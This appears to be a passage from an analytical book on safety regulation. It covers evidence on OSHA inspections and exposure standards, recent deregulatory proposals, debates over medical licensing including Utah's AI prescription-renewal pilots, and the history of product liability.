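The first studies of OSHA's effect on injuries found little or none, as one would expect from these numbers. John Mendeloff used hiring rates, the share of young men in the workforce and similar factors to predict manufacturing injuries for 1970–75 without OSHA. His predictions matched what happened. W. Kip Viscusi compared industries and found that those with more inspections in 1972–75 had no better injury records. When he extended the data to 1983, he found that inspections had reduced injuries that led to lost workdays by 1.5–3.6%. He attributed the different result to having more years of data, since he saw no sign that OSHA had become more effective.

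OSHA tends to visit plants that have just had a bad year, and injuries there would probably fall anyway. This makes it hard to measure OSHA's effect by studying individual plants. A 1981 study of Maine factories found that citations cut days lost to injury by 23% in plants with over 200 workers. But the plants OSHA had visited started with far more lost days than the others, so much of the improvement could have been a return to normal.

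Robert Smith and David McCaffrey avoided this problem by comparing plants inspected early in a year with plants inspected late in the same year. Both groups had been chosen for the same reasons, but the plants inspected early had more time to fix their hazards. Smith found fewer injuries after inspections in 1973 and no effect in 1974, and McCaffrey found no effect in 1976–78. The method's weakness is that it gives a plant less than a year to improve.

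Mendeloff got a more encouraging result for particular kinds of injury. OSHA's early standards dealt heavily with machinery, and he estimated that by 1975 they had reduced injuries to workers caught in or between equipment by 27%. Those were only about a tenth of all injuries, so the overall reduction was 2–3%, and a rise in strains and sprains hid it. The federal coupler law of 1893 similarly reduced the accidents it addressed while other accidents kept rising.

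Wayne Gray and John Scholz reported larger effects. In a 1990 study of big, dangerous factories, they estimated that enforcement had cut injuries by 10–16%. Over nine-tenths of that reduction came from plants that feared an inspection but had not had one. Smith objected that a fall of 16% would be obvious in the national figures. Such small fines also seem unlikely to have frightened firms that much. In 1993, Gray and Scholz found that inspections with penalties reduced a plant's injuries by 22% over four years. Only 9.3% of the plants received a penalty, so the effect across all plants was about 2%.

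That effect seems to have faded. Gray and Mendeloff (2005) found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19% in 1979–85, 12% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They could not explain the decline. In a companion study of factories with fewer than 250 workers, they still found an effect in 1992–98, but it was larger for injuries that OSHA's standards do not address (11%) than for injuries they do address (7%). Mendeloff and Gray think a fine makes managers pay more attention to safety in general. Another possibility is that injuries at these plants had been unusually high and were returning to normal, which would also reduce every kind of injury.

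Leeth concludes from these studies that OSHA costs more than its safety gains are worth and that more inspections or bigger fines would not help much. He does not want to abolish it, because he thinks too little is known about its voluntary programmes and its effect on disease. He recommends inspecting many firms once instead of a few firms repeatedly, because first inspections do the most good.

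### Random inspections and press releases

The best evidence for OSHA comes from California, where the state's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random, rather than because they had just had a bad year. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, followed 409 of these workplaces and 409 that were eligible for an inspection but did not get one, from 1996 to 2006.

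Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a likely range of about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues measured both from workers' compensation claims, which are harder to manipulate than firms' OSHA logs. They found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of survival.

The study was not quite a randomised experiment. The researchers knew which workplaces the agency had picked but not the full list it had picked from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip a workplace. For these reasons the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review, rates the study's evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections,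 which makes it unlikely that the matching produced the result.

An effect of this size is compatible with the disappointing national studies. If OSHA inspected 1% of workplaces a year and each visit cut injuries by 9.4% for five years, about 5% of workplaces would be benefiting at any time, and the national injury rate would be only about 0.5% lower. An inspection can be well worth making even if the agency makes too few to change the national rate much.

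Inspections could do more if other firms heard about them. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties, generally above a cutoff of about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the California study, compared workplaces near employers just above the cutoff with workplaces near otherwise similar employers just below it. He found that after a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. Employers seem to have worried about how their own workers would react. The result makes Gray and Scholz's deterrence effect easier to believe, since a firm may fear bad publicity much more than a fine.

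### Benzene, cotton dust and disease

All of this evidence concerns injuries. The Bureau's census leaves out deaths from illness unless an injury brought on the illness, so the fall from 38 deaths a day to 14 doesn't measure changes in deaths from disease.

Liability gives an employer little reason to prevent diseases that take decades to appear. In an invented example, a dusty mill makes a worker ill in 25 years, and his claim is then worth $100,000. At 5% interest, that future claim costs the mill about $30,000 today, or about $6,000 if he has only a one-in-five chance of proving that the mill caused his illness. Insurance premiums based on recent claims would not reflect this future cost. Workers also can't demand higher pay for a danger they don't know about.

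A limit on exposure avoids these problems, because an inspector can measure the air long before anyone falls ill. Deciding how low to set the limit is difficult, and the Supreme Court gave OSHA its main instructions on this in two cases.

The first case concerned benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit from ten parts per million to one, on the principle that no exposure to a cause of cancer is safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA must first show that the existing exposure poses a significant risk. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

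OSHA did the calculations and in 1987 adopted the same limit of one part per million. The researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposures above that level during the nine years of delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. Critics of drug regulation count the patients who die while a good drug waits for approval, and delaying a safety rule can also cause deaths that are hard to see.

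The second case concerned cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung. Early on, mill workers feel tightness in the chest when they return to work on Mondays. Years of exposure can cause permanent damage that looks much like the effects of smoking, so compensation claims were hard to win. According to the record before the Court, at least 35,000 current and retired cotton workers, about one in twelve, had the most disabling form.

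Before 1978 the limit on cotton dust was 1,000 micrograms of total dust per cubic metre of air. OSHA's new standard allowed 200 micrograms of fine dust in yarn making and 750 in weaving. Mills had to meet these limits mainly through ventilation and cleaner machinery, and they had to give workers medical examinations. Textile companies sued, arguing that OSHA had to show the benefits justified the costs. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 5–3 in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). The Act requires "feasible" limits, which the Court took to mean limits capable of being achieved. In the Court's view, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health first.

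The standard cost much less than predicted. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1995 that OSHA had expected it to cost about $280 million a year in 1982 dollars, and that the industry had spent about $83 million. Many mills replaced old equipment with faster machines that also gave off less dust, so higher output offset part of the cost. This is the best example of the modernising effect that Michaels, when he ran OSHA, claimed its rules had.

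By the usual estimates, the share of textile workers with brown lung fell from about 20% in the 1970s to about 1% by the mid-1980s. OSHA had expected about 13% of yarn workers to have at least mild symptoms under the new cotton dust limit. If 20% was about 40,000 people and the rule caused the entire decline, the industry paid roughly $2,200 a year for each case avoided.

The rule probably doesn't account for the whole decline. Foreign competition was already pushing mills to modernise, and it closed many of the oldest ones. Workers who left because they were ill also dropped out of the later figures. But the mills had had decades to clean up, and cases fell this quickly only once the law set a limit. Neither compensation nor the labour market had achieved that. Leeth is sceptical of OSHA's effect on injuries but thinks the agency can be most useful on health hazards, which workers know least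 about.

### The rollback since July 2025

On July 1, 2025, OSHA published one final rule and 25 proposed ones, most of them meant to loosen requirements, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The final rule lets OSHA change construction standards without consulting its advisory committee on construction. The committee has nevertheless recommended dropping several of the proposals. In July 2026, OSHA reopened the record on 14 of the 25 proposals, according to AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026).

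Many of the proposals would let employers use different kinds of respirator under the standards for particular substances, including cotton dust and benzene, without changing the exposure limits. Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026), a law firm's summary, says hearings on more than 20 proposals were to begin on August 19, 2026. Employers must follow the existing standards until OSHA issues final rules.

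Democrats are projected to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) predicts that they will scrutinise the agencies' budgets and priorities, though President Trump's administration will still write workplace safety rules.

One proposal would narrow the Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to deal with recognised hazards that no specific standard covers. It would exempt dangers that can't be removed from a professional activity without fundamentally changing it. The idea comes from a 2014 case in which a court upheld OSHA's citation of SeaWorld after a killer whale drowned a trainer. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, dissented, arguing that the agency should not regulate the normal dangers of sports and entertainment.

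OSHA estimates that the change could affect more than 115,000 athletes, musicians and entertainment workers. Construction Owners lists earlier citations under the clause against a Broadway show whose performers were hurt in aerial stunts and against the producers of the film *Rust*, after a loaded prop gun killed a crew member on set. The Economic Policy Institute has asked OSHA to withdraw the proposal. Barab thinks the proposal could also cover motor racing, combat training and dangerous journalism. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, OSHA will probably continue to use the clause vigorously in other industries, but there is some risk for temporary workers, minors and junior crew if employers make only token efforts to protect them.

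*Rust* shows how much will depend on the exemption's wording. A film can have a gunfight without live ammunition on the set, so that hazard should fall outside the exemption. A stunt performer's fall is harder to classify, because a harness may reduce the danger but may also ruin the shot.

**Ladders.** A 2016 rule gives employers until November 2036 to fit a fall-arrest or ladder safety system to every fixed ladder that rises more than 24 feet. In April 2026 OSHA proposed to drop the deadline and apply the requirement only to new and replacement ladders. Petroleum and chemical industry groups had asked for a change, arguing that refitting old ladders would cost a great deal and do little for safety.

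Boyle argues against the change by citing the death of David Roy, who had a heart attack on a caged ladder at a Dow chemical plant in 2011 and fell about 30 feet. Roy's union believes the rule could have saved him. OSHA wrote the rule after reviewing research that found cages, the traditional protection, don't prevent deaths in a fall. That research supports replacing cages but doesn't show how many lives a fixed date for doing so would save. Falls from more than 30 feet killed about 90 American workers in 2024, a total that includes falls from roofs, scaffolds and towers. Deaths from fixed ladders must be well below that, so the number of lives at stake each year is probably small, though the deaths would add up if old ladders stayed in use for decades.

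The United States has no federal workplace heat standard. The Biden administration proposed one in 2024, and OSHA held hearings in June and July 2025. The agency now plans a revised proposal for December 2026 and final action in October 2027. ISHN reports that Barab predicts a much weaker version. Employers called the original proposal too prescriptive, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Federal Heat Safety Rule Still Moving Forward* (2026) warns members that even a revised rule could bring significant new obligations.

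Extreme heat and cold killed 53 workers in 2024, according to official figures. The true number is probably higher, because heat can cause heart attacks that nobody records as work injuries. Seven states have their own heat rules, adopted at different times, so researchers can compare them with other states. OSHA's other standards seldom allow such comparisons.

**Silica in mines.** The most consequential of these disputes may be over silica dust in mines. Coal seams are getting thinner, so miners cut through more rock, which produces dust containing silica. Barab cites a federal estimate that about a fifth of coal miners in Central Appalachia have black lung, the highest rate in more than 25 years.

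In 2024 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) halved the silica limit to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. It expected the rule to prevent about 1,000 deaths and nearly 4,000 cases of black lung. A federal appeals court suspended the rule in April 2025, days before coal mines had to comply, and MSHA has continued to enforce the older standards.

On November 10, 2026, MSHA proposed a revised rule that keeps the 50-microgram limit. MSHA describes the changes as practical improvements to monitoring, medical checks and respirators (gHale, 2026, *Updated Silica Dust Rule for Miners*). Barab objects that they would make the limit hard to enforce. Inspectors would allow a 21% margin for measurement error, so a mine would break the rule only above about 60 micrograms. Only samples taken by MSHA inspectors could lead to a citation, whereas under the 2024 rule a company's own samples could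 too.

Some margin is reasonable, because dust readings vary and a mine exactly at the limit would sometimes test above it. The restriction on sampling matters more. Inspectors generally visit underground mines four times a year. If a mine exceeds the limit on one shift in ten, four random samples a year have only a 34% chance of catching one of those shifts, and operators who know inspectors are on site can be more careful that day. An argument for the restriction is that companies may sample less honestly if a bad result brings a fine.

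Mining companies have welcomed the proposal, and miners' advocates call it a "death sentence", according to Focal News' *MSHA Proposes Weakening Silica Dust Rule as Black Lung Cases Surge* (2026). The two sides are partly comparing it with different rules. The proposal is weaker than the 2024 rule, which has never taken effect, and stricter on paper than the roughly 100-microgram limit that mines must meet today. Comments are due 60 days after publication, so miners will work under the older limit well into 2027.

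## The modern dispute over medical licences, 1962–2026

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman proposed that states stop licensing doctors. By then doctors had antibiotics and vaccines, so patients had far more to lose from a bad doctor than they did in the 1840s. No state has done so, but many have since let nurses and midwives do work that once required a doctor. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software handles prescription renewals.

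### Friedman, Arrow and Leland

Friedman wanted certification instead of licensing. A state or private body would vouch for doctors who met its standard, and anyone else could still treat willing patients. Hospitals and large medical groups would also screen doctors, because they outlast any one doctor's career and have a reputation to protect. Patients could still sue over fraud or negligence.

Friedman thought licensing both lowered the quality of care and raised its price. He argued that limiting the number of doctors leaves some patients without one, and that uniform training discourages experiment. He also argued that doctors who depend on their colleagues for a place at the local hospital are reluctant to testify against them in malpractice suits. As Graboyes recalls in *Goat Glands versus Polio Vaccine*, Friedman compared the system to a medieval guild and called the AMA one of the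 country's strongest labour unions.

In his 1963 article on medical care, Arrow argued that patients have to trust the doctor because they buy care rarely, often in an emergency, and can't easily judge it even afterwards. He listed licensing, certification and no intervention as possible responses. He thought the choice among them depends on how hard it is for buyers to choose unaided and how much harm a mistake does. He did not try to prove that licensing is better than certification.

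Some evidence counts against Friedman's substitutes for licensing. Localio and colleagues (1991), using New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim, so the threat of a suit is much weaker than the law suggests. Information also has limits, since Flexner's bad ratings had no detectable effect on doctors with established practices. Hospital reputation is more promising, but it covers only doctors who need a hospital.

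Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, worked out when a minimum standard helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has equal numbers of bad, fair and good doctors. A visit is worth $20, $80 or $140 to the patient, respectively, and the doctors need at least $10, $60 or $90 a visit to stay in practice. Patients can't tell the doctors apart, so they will pay at most the average value, $80, and the good doctors leave. The average then drops to $50, so the fair doctors leave too and only the bad ones remain.

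If the state bars the bad doctors, the average visit is worth $110, so at any price between $90 and $110 the fair and good doctors both stay, and patients get at least what they pay for. Leland found that a standard is most likely to help where buyers care a lot about quality, better quality costs little extra to supply, demand doesn't depend much on price, and few people want a cheap, low-quality version. Medicine fits some of these conditions well, but the last is doubtful, since a patient with no doctor nearby might gladly see someone with less training.

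The model also shows why a profession shouldn't set its own standard. The good doctors in the example would like to bar the fair ones too, because they could then charge up to $140. The town would lose visits worth $80 that cost only $60 to provide. Leland found that a profession could set the standard too low or too high, but that too high was more likely, because the profession gains from higher prices and doesn't bear the patients' losses. Doctors already in practice have even less to lose from a stricter rule, because they usually keep their licences.

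Leland's result therefore supports part of Arrow's case and part of Friedman's. It doesn't establish how strict the rules for American medicine should be, but states have changed those rules often enough to provide some evidence.

### Nurse practitioners

Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. Some states require them to work under an agreement with a doctor, while others let them practise independently. In 2013, California's legislature considered a bill to free them from supervision, as 17 states had already done. The state's medical association opposed the bill, and AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, supported it. More than half the states now allow independent practice.

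In a randomised trial in New York, Mundinger and colleagues (2000) assigned 1,316 patients without a regular doctor to primary care from either nurse practitioners or doctors. The nurse practitioners had the same authority as the doctors. Six months later the two groups were about equally healthy. The trial is good evidence for routine care, but it was too short and too small to detect rare mistakes, such as a missed cancer.

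Kleiner and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, compared states with different rules on what nurse practitioners could prescribe. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, and doctors earned more under them. Looser rules had no visible effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. This is weak evidence about quality, because few infant deaths depend on who does a check-up. The effect on prices fits Friedman's account better.

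Wider prescribing rights can also bring care to people who would otherwise go without. Alexander and Schnell's *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (2019) found that mental health improved and suicides fell after states let nurse practitioners prescribe independently. The gains were concentrated in places with few psychiatrists.

The most worrying result comes from emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which gave its nurse practitioners full practice rights in December 2016. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied 44 of these departments. Sicker patients might be sent to doctors, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the study used the staff rota. On days with more nurse practitioners on duty, patients were more likely to see one for reasons unrelated to their illness.

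Patients who saw nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer than those who saw doctors and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days. The gap was wider for complicated cases. But individuals differed so much that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time, so a licence is only a rough guide to a person's skill.

These findings are compatible because the alternatives to a nurse practitioner differ. An emergency department can often use a doctor instead, but in a county without a psychiatrist there may be nobody else.

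### Midwives

Between 1989 and 2021, 27 states began to license midwives who are not nurses. Unlike the midwife laws of 1900–1940, most of these laws loosened the rules, because many of the states had banned such midwives. The most common type of licence requires at least two years of clinical training and attendance at 55 births, but no academic degree.

In *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes*, Kiser (2024) used the dates of these laws in a difference-in-differences study and found that home births rose by 20–30%, or about 4,000 a year. Most of the increase came from college-educated women with low-risk pregnancies who paid for the births themselves. The increase was larger in rural counties, and home births rose by 64% among Black mothers, compared with 20% among white mothers.

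Kiser found little sign that the laws affected babies' or mothers' health. Birth weights, admissions to intensive care and infant deaths did not change detectably. Seizures in newborns rose by 20%, from a base of about one birth in 2,000, but that result came from only five states and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The increase is also implausibly large. Licensing moved about two births in every thousand from hospital to home, so nearly one in twenty of those babies would have had to have a seizure to account for it.

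The same arithmetic weakens the reassuring results. Snowden and colleagues (2015) compared planned hospital births in Oregon with births that women had planned to have elsewhere, including those that ended in a hospital transfer. About 3.9 babies per thousand died around the time of birth in the out-of-hospital group, compared with 1.8 in the hospital group. If the extra home births carried that additional risk, the overall infant death rate would rise by only about 0.004 per thousand births. Kiser could rule out only a rise above 0.33 per thousand, about 75 times larger.

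On Oregon's figures, 4,000 more home births would mean about eight more deaths a year. That estimate has its own problems, because women who choose home birth differ from those who don't, and licensing in Oregon was then optional. It also omits the benefits mothers see in having fewer interventions. Oregon women who planned a birth outside hospital had far fewer caesareans, and Kiser cites two studies in which wider rights for nurse-midwives reduced caesareans with little effect on health.

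### Telehealth across state lines

A doctor normally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. During the COVID-19 pandemic nearly every state waived or loosened this rule, so patients could have video appointments with doctors licensed elsewhere. Most of the waivers have since expired.

Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) found that about 5% of Medicare patients who used telemedicine in the first half of 2021 had an appointment with a clinician in another state. More than half of these appointments involved patients who lived near a state border, and in about 60% the patient had already seen the same clinician in person. The licensing waivers mainly let people keep seeing a clinician they knew, which seems unlikely to threaten safety.

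There is much less evidence on how the waivers affected health. They began when patients were avoiding hospitals and telehealth use was widespread, so comparing health before and after them reveals little about their effect. The best-known abuse involved a separate federal waiver, which let clinicians prescribe controlled drugs without first meeting the patient in person. In 2024 prosecutors charged two leaders of the online company Done with distributing Adderall, a stimulant, to people who had no medical need for it.

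### Taking a licence away

A licence certifies what a doctor knew on entering the profession. *Finding Historical Context in Medical Regulation* cites research suggesting that doctors perform worse the longer they have practised, so the state's power to withdraw a licence matters at least as much as the entry test.

John Brinkley's career shows what can happen when the power to revoke licences is slow or local. He had a diploma-mill degree and became rich in Kansas by implanting goat testicles in men who thought they were impotent. He signed 42 death certificates for patients who, by some accounts, were not ill when they arrived. Kansas revoked his licence in 1930. He then nearly won the governorship as a write-in candidate, hoping to appoint a board that would restore it, and later moved to Texas, where he kept treating patients. Congress later created a national data bank, which opened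 in 1990, so that boards and hospitals could check whether a doctor had been in trouble in other states.

Graboyes asks how rules can stop quacks like Brinkley without stopping people like Jonas Salk, who developed the first polio vaccine. The question suits rules on experiments but not licensing, because Salk's credentials were never in doubt and no licensing board stood in his way. A better test of medical licensing is how many quacks like Brinkley it removes from practice.

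Medical boards began to discipline doctors seriously only in the 1960s, and they still do so unevenly. The consumer group Public Citizen calculated that in 2017–19 Kentucky's board took 2.29 serious disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, while the District of Columbia's took 0.29. Doctors in Kentucky are unlikely to be eight times worse than those in the District, so much of the difference must come from the boards. The group's 2011 report found that state boards had taken no action against 55% of 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or removed their right to practise there.

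A small number of doctors also cause a large share of recorded harm. Studdert and colleagues (2016) found that about 1% of doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims over ten years. Some of these doctors work in risky specialties, but licensing boards could at least review doctors with several claims first.

The entry tests give some information about how doctors later perform. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania and found that hospital patients were less likely to die if their doctor had scored higher on the licensing exam. Papadakis and colleagues (2005) found that doctors whom boards had disciplined were three times as likely as their classmates to have behaved unprofessionally in medical school. Both results support testing doctors on entry, but they don't show that a legal ban on unlicensed practice is necessary, since a certificate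 could report the same scores.

### Doctors trained abroad

Foreign-trained doctors have usually had to repeat their residency, the supervised hospital training after medical school, even if they had practised for years. In 2023 Tennessee became the first state to pass a law letting some of them skip the second residency. They must pass the usual exams and work for two years at a hospital on a provisional licence before getting a full one. More than a dozen states had passed similar laws by the end of 2025.

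Supporters often cite Tsugawa and colleagues (2017), who found that 11.2% of older hospital patients treated by foreign-trained doctors died within 30 days, compared with 11.6% of those treated by American graduates. But those foreign graduates had qualified under the old rules, which generally required an American residency, so the study does not test that requirement, though it shows that foreign medical schools can produce good doctors. The new laws are too recent to have produced much evidence, but their staggered dates should eventually allow a comparison.

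### Software that renews prescriptions

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the trade agrees. Under such an agreement, the company Doctronic offers Utah residents renewals of about 190 medicines for $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The patient answers questions, and the AI either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The AI can't start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

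Utah also has agreements with other companies, including Legion Health and Nolla Health. In all three pilots, doctors at first review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The table shows what must happen before the AI is given more freedom.

| Company | What the AI does | Test before doctors review less |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews common medicines | 250 renewals in each group of medicines |
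| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric medicines | Over 98% agreement with doctors on 250 requests |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no missed safety exclusions |

Doctronic originally needed only 250 renewals in total. The state later changed this requirement and removed two drugs from the list, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even the new test can miss rare dangers, because a mistake that happens once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in 250.

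Perrone (2026) writes in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from news reports. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, were overseeing it. In spring 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal, and it kept the programme going. A working group that the board set up in 2026 now comments on new proposals.

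One could suspect the board's motives, as Friedman did the AMA's, since doctors earn money from the appointments that software might replace. Its medical argument is still serious. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of an August 2026 article, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote that public documents don't show that the system can see test results. Utah's response is to limit the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician. The board also compares the AI with a proper check-up, but some patients would otherwise have run out of medicine.

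In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which says the results look very reasonable, reports that at least one of two doctors agreed in 97% of cases. These figures are consistent if two doctors reviewed every case, with both agreeing in about 85% of cases, one agreeing in 12%, and neither agreeing in 3%. The doctors would then have agreed with each other 88% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the AI.

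Reviewers thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor. Too much caution is the safer error in a trial, but it reduces the convenience that is the service's main purpose.

From January to September 2026, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of the total completed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

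Doctronic says it has had no adverse events. This tells us little about how the AI would perform alone, because doctors could stop its mistakes. Even if doctors had been unable to intervene, 600 renewals with no serious harm would be compatible with a true rate of serious harm as high as one in 200. In a joint letter to the board, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates don't by themselves establish that the tool is safe to use independently. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI or to ordinary renewal, and then counted hospital visits and missed doses, would be much more informative.

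Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, but the trial was still in its supervised phase in early November, according to Tanner (2026) in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. In October, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

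### Who answers for the software

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain to the board that issued the licence or sue the doctor. Utah tries to preserve both routes. Each prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, and the company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI. But Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The state says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and its slides for the board list a change to the terms. A cap and an arbitration clause could still make a modest claim too expensive to pursue, which would weaken the malpractice threat that Friedman relied on.

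*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, includes a long-term option to license AI much as states license doctors. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division could discipline it afterwards. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human.

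Licensing software would have some advantages over licensing doctors. Regulators can test one system on thousands of cases before any patient uses it, and can stop every copy at once by withdrawing the licence. But a single fault also reaches every patient, and an update can change a system that has already passed. The comparison with cars works better for software than for doctors, since buyers can judge other copies by the record of one. This supports Friedman's argument about reputation, but only if someone outside the company collects and publishes the record.

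Other states have instead restricted some uses of AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. From January through July 2026, 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care. If the bans and Utah's permissions last, researchers will be able to compare them.

Congress could settle part of the question nationally. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would let an AI count as a prescriber if the FDA approved it and the state authorised it. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reported that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

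## Product liability and software

Utah could require malpractice insurance and a named doctor from the companies in its prescription trials because they needed its permission to operate. Most software companies don't need anyone's permission, so a person harmed by their products depends on general liability law, which developed around physical goods. Between 1916 and the 1960s, American courts made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even when the injured person hadn't bought them. Software mostly stayed outside these rules. In the European Union, product liability rules will cover software from December 9, 2026.

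### From contracts to strict liability

In the nineteenth century, someone injured by a badly made product could usually sue only the shop that sold it. Courts held that a manufacturer owed care only to people it had a contract with, and its contract was with the shop. The main exception was for goods that were dangerous by nature, such as poisons.

Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when a wooden wheel collapsed and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and had not inspected it, though a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. Buick argued that it owed MacPherson nothing because it had sold the car to the dealer. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court rejected this argument, pointing out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He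 held that a manufacturer owes care to the people it can expect to use its product, if the product would be dangerous when carelessly made. Other states gradually followed.

MacPherson's victory still rested on negligence, so later victims had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. California's Supreme Court removed that burden in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a combined saw, drill and lathe. Weak screws let part of the machine work loose while he was shaping a piece of wood, and the wood flew out and struck his forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to complain under its warranty. Justice Roger Traynor held that the warranty didn't matter, because a manufacturer that sells a product knowing that customers will use it without checking for defects is liable if a defect injures someone. Traynor wanted the firms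 that sold the goods to bear the cost of injuries, since the victims could do little to protect themselves.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers that publishes summaries of the law, adopted a similar rule in 1965 as section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A seller is liable for physical harm even if it took all possible care. The product must be both defective and unreasonably dangerous, as Drews points out in *Strict producer liability and safety in the general aviation industry*, so a seller is not liable merely because a sharp knife cuts someone. Most states adopted the rule within about fifteen years.

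Courts now recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, such as a cracked blade on one saw in ten thousand. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, so every saw has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they could have avoided.

Liability is strict in practice only for manufacturing defects. Under the institute's 1998 restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to the test for negligence. In the earlier saw example, the $1,000 guard prevents $2,000 of expected harm a year, so a saw sold without any guard has a defective design. The $2,500 guard costs $1,500 more but prevents only $500 more harm, so using the cheaper guard is not a defect.

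### When liability works better than rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

| Condition | Liability does better when | Rules do better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The firm understands its own hazards best | A regulator can do research that no single firm would pay for |
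| Ability to pay | The firm could pay for the worst accident | The harm could exceed everything the firm owns |
| Chance of a suit | Victims can identify and prove the cause | The harm appears late, or is spread thinly over many people |
| Running costs | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | Suits are frequent and expensive |

These conditions fit much of the history of American workplaces. An employer knew more about his own machines than a state inspector did, which favoured workers' compensation. Diseases that develop slowly, such as brown lung, favoured safety rules. Shavell thought that, by these conditions, societies' choices between the two methods look broadly sensible.

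The condition about ability to pay matters most for disasters. Suppose a firm worth $10 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because it could not pay full damages.

If a safety system cost $1 million a year and halved the chance of the disaster, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so the firm should install it. Under strict liability, though, the system would save the firm only $50,000 a year. Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive, because a careful firm owes nothing and would save its full $100,000 in expected liability, but that is still only a tenth of the system's cost.

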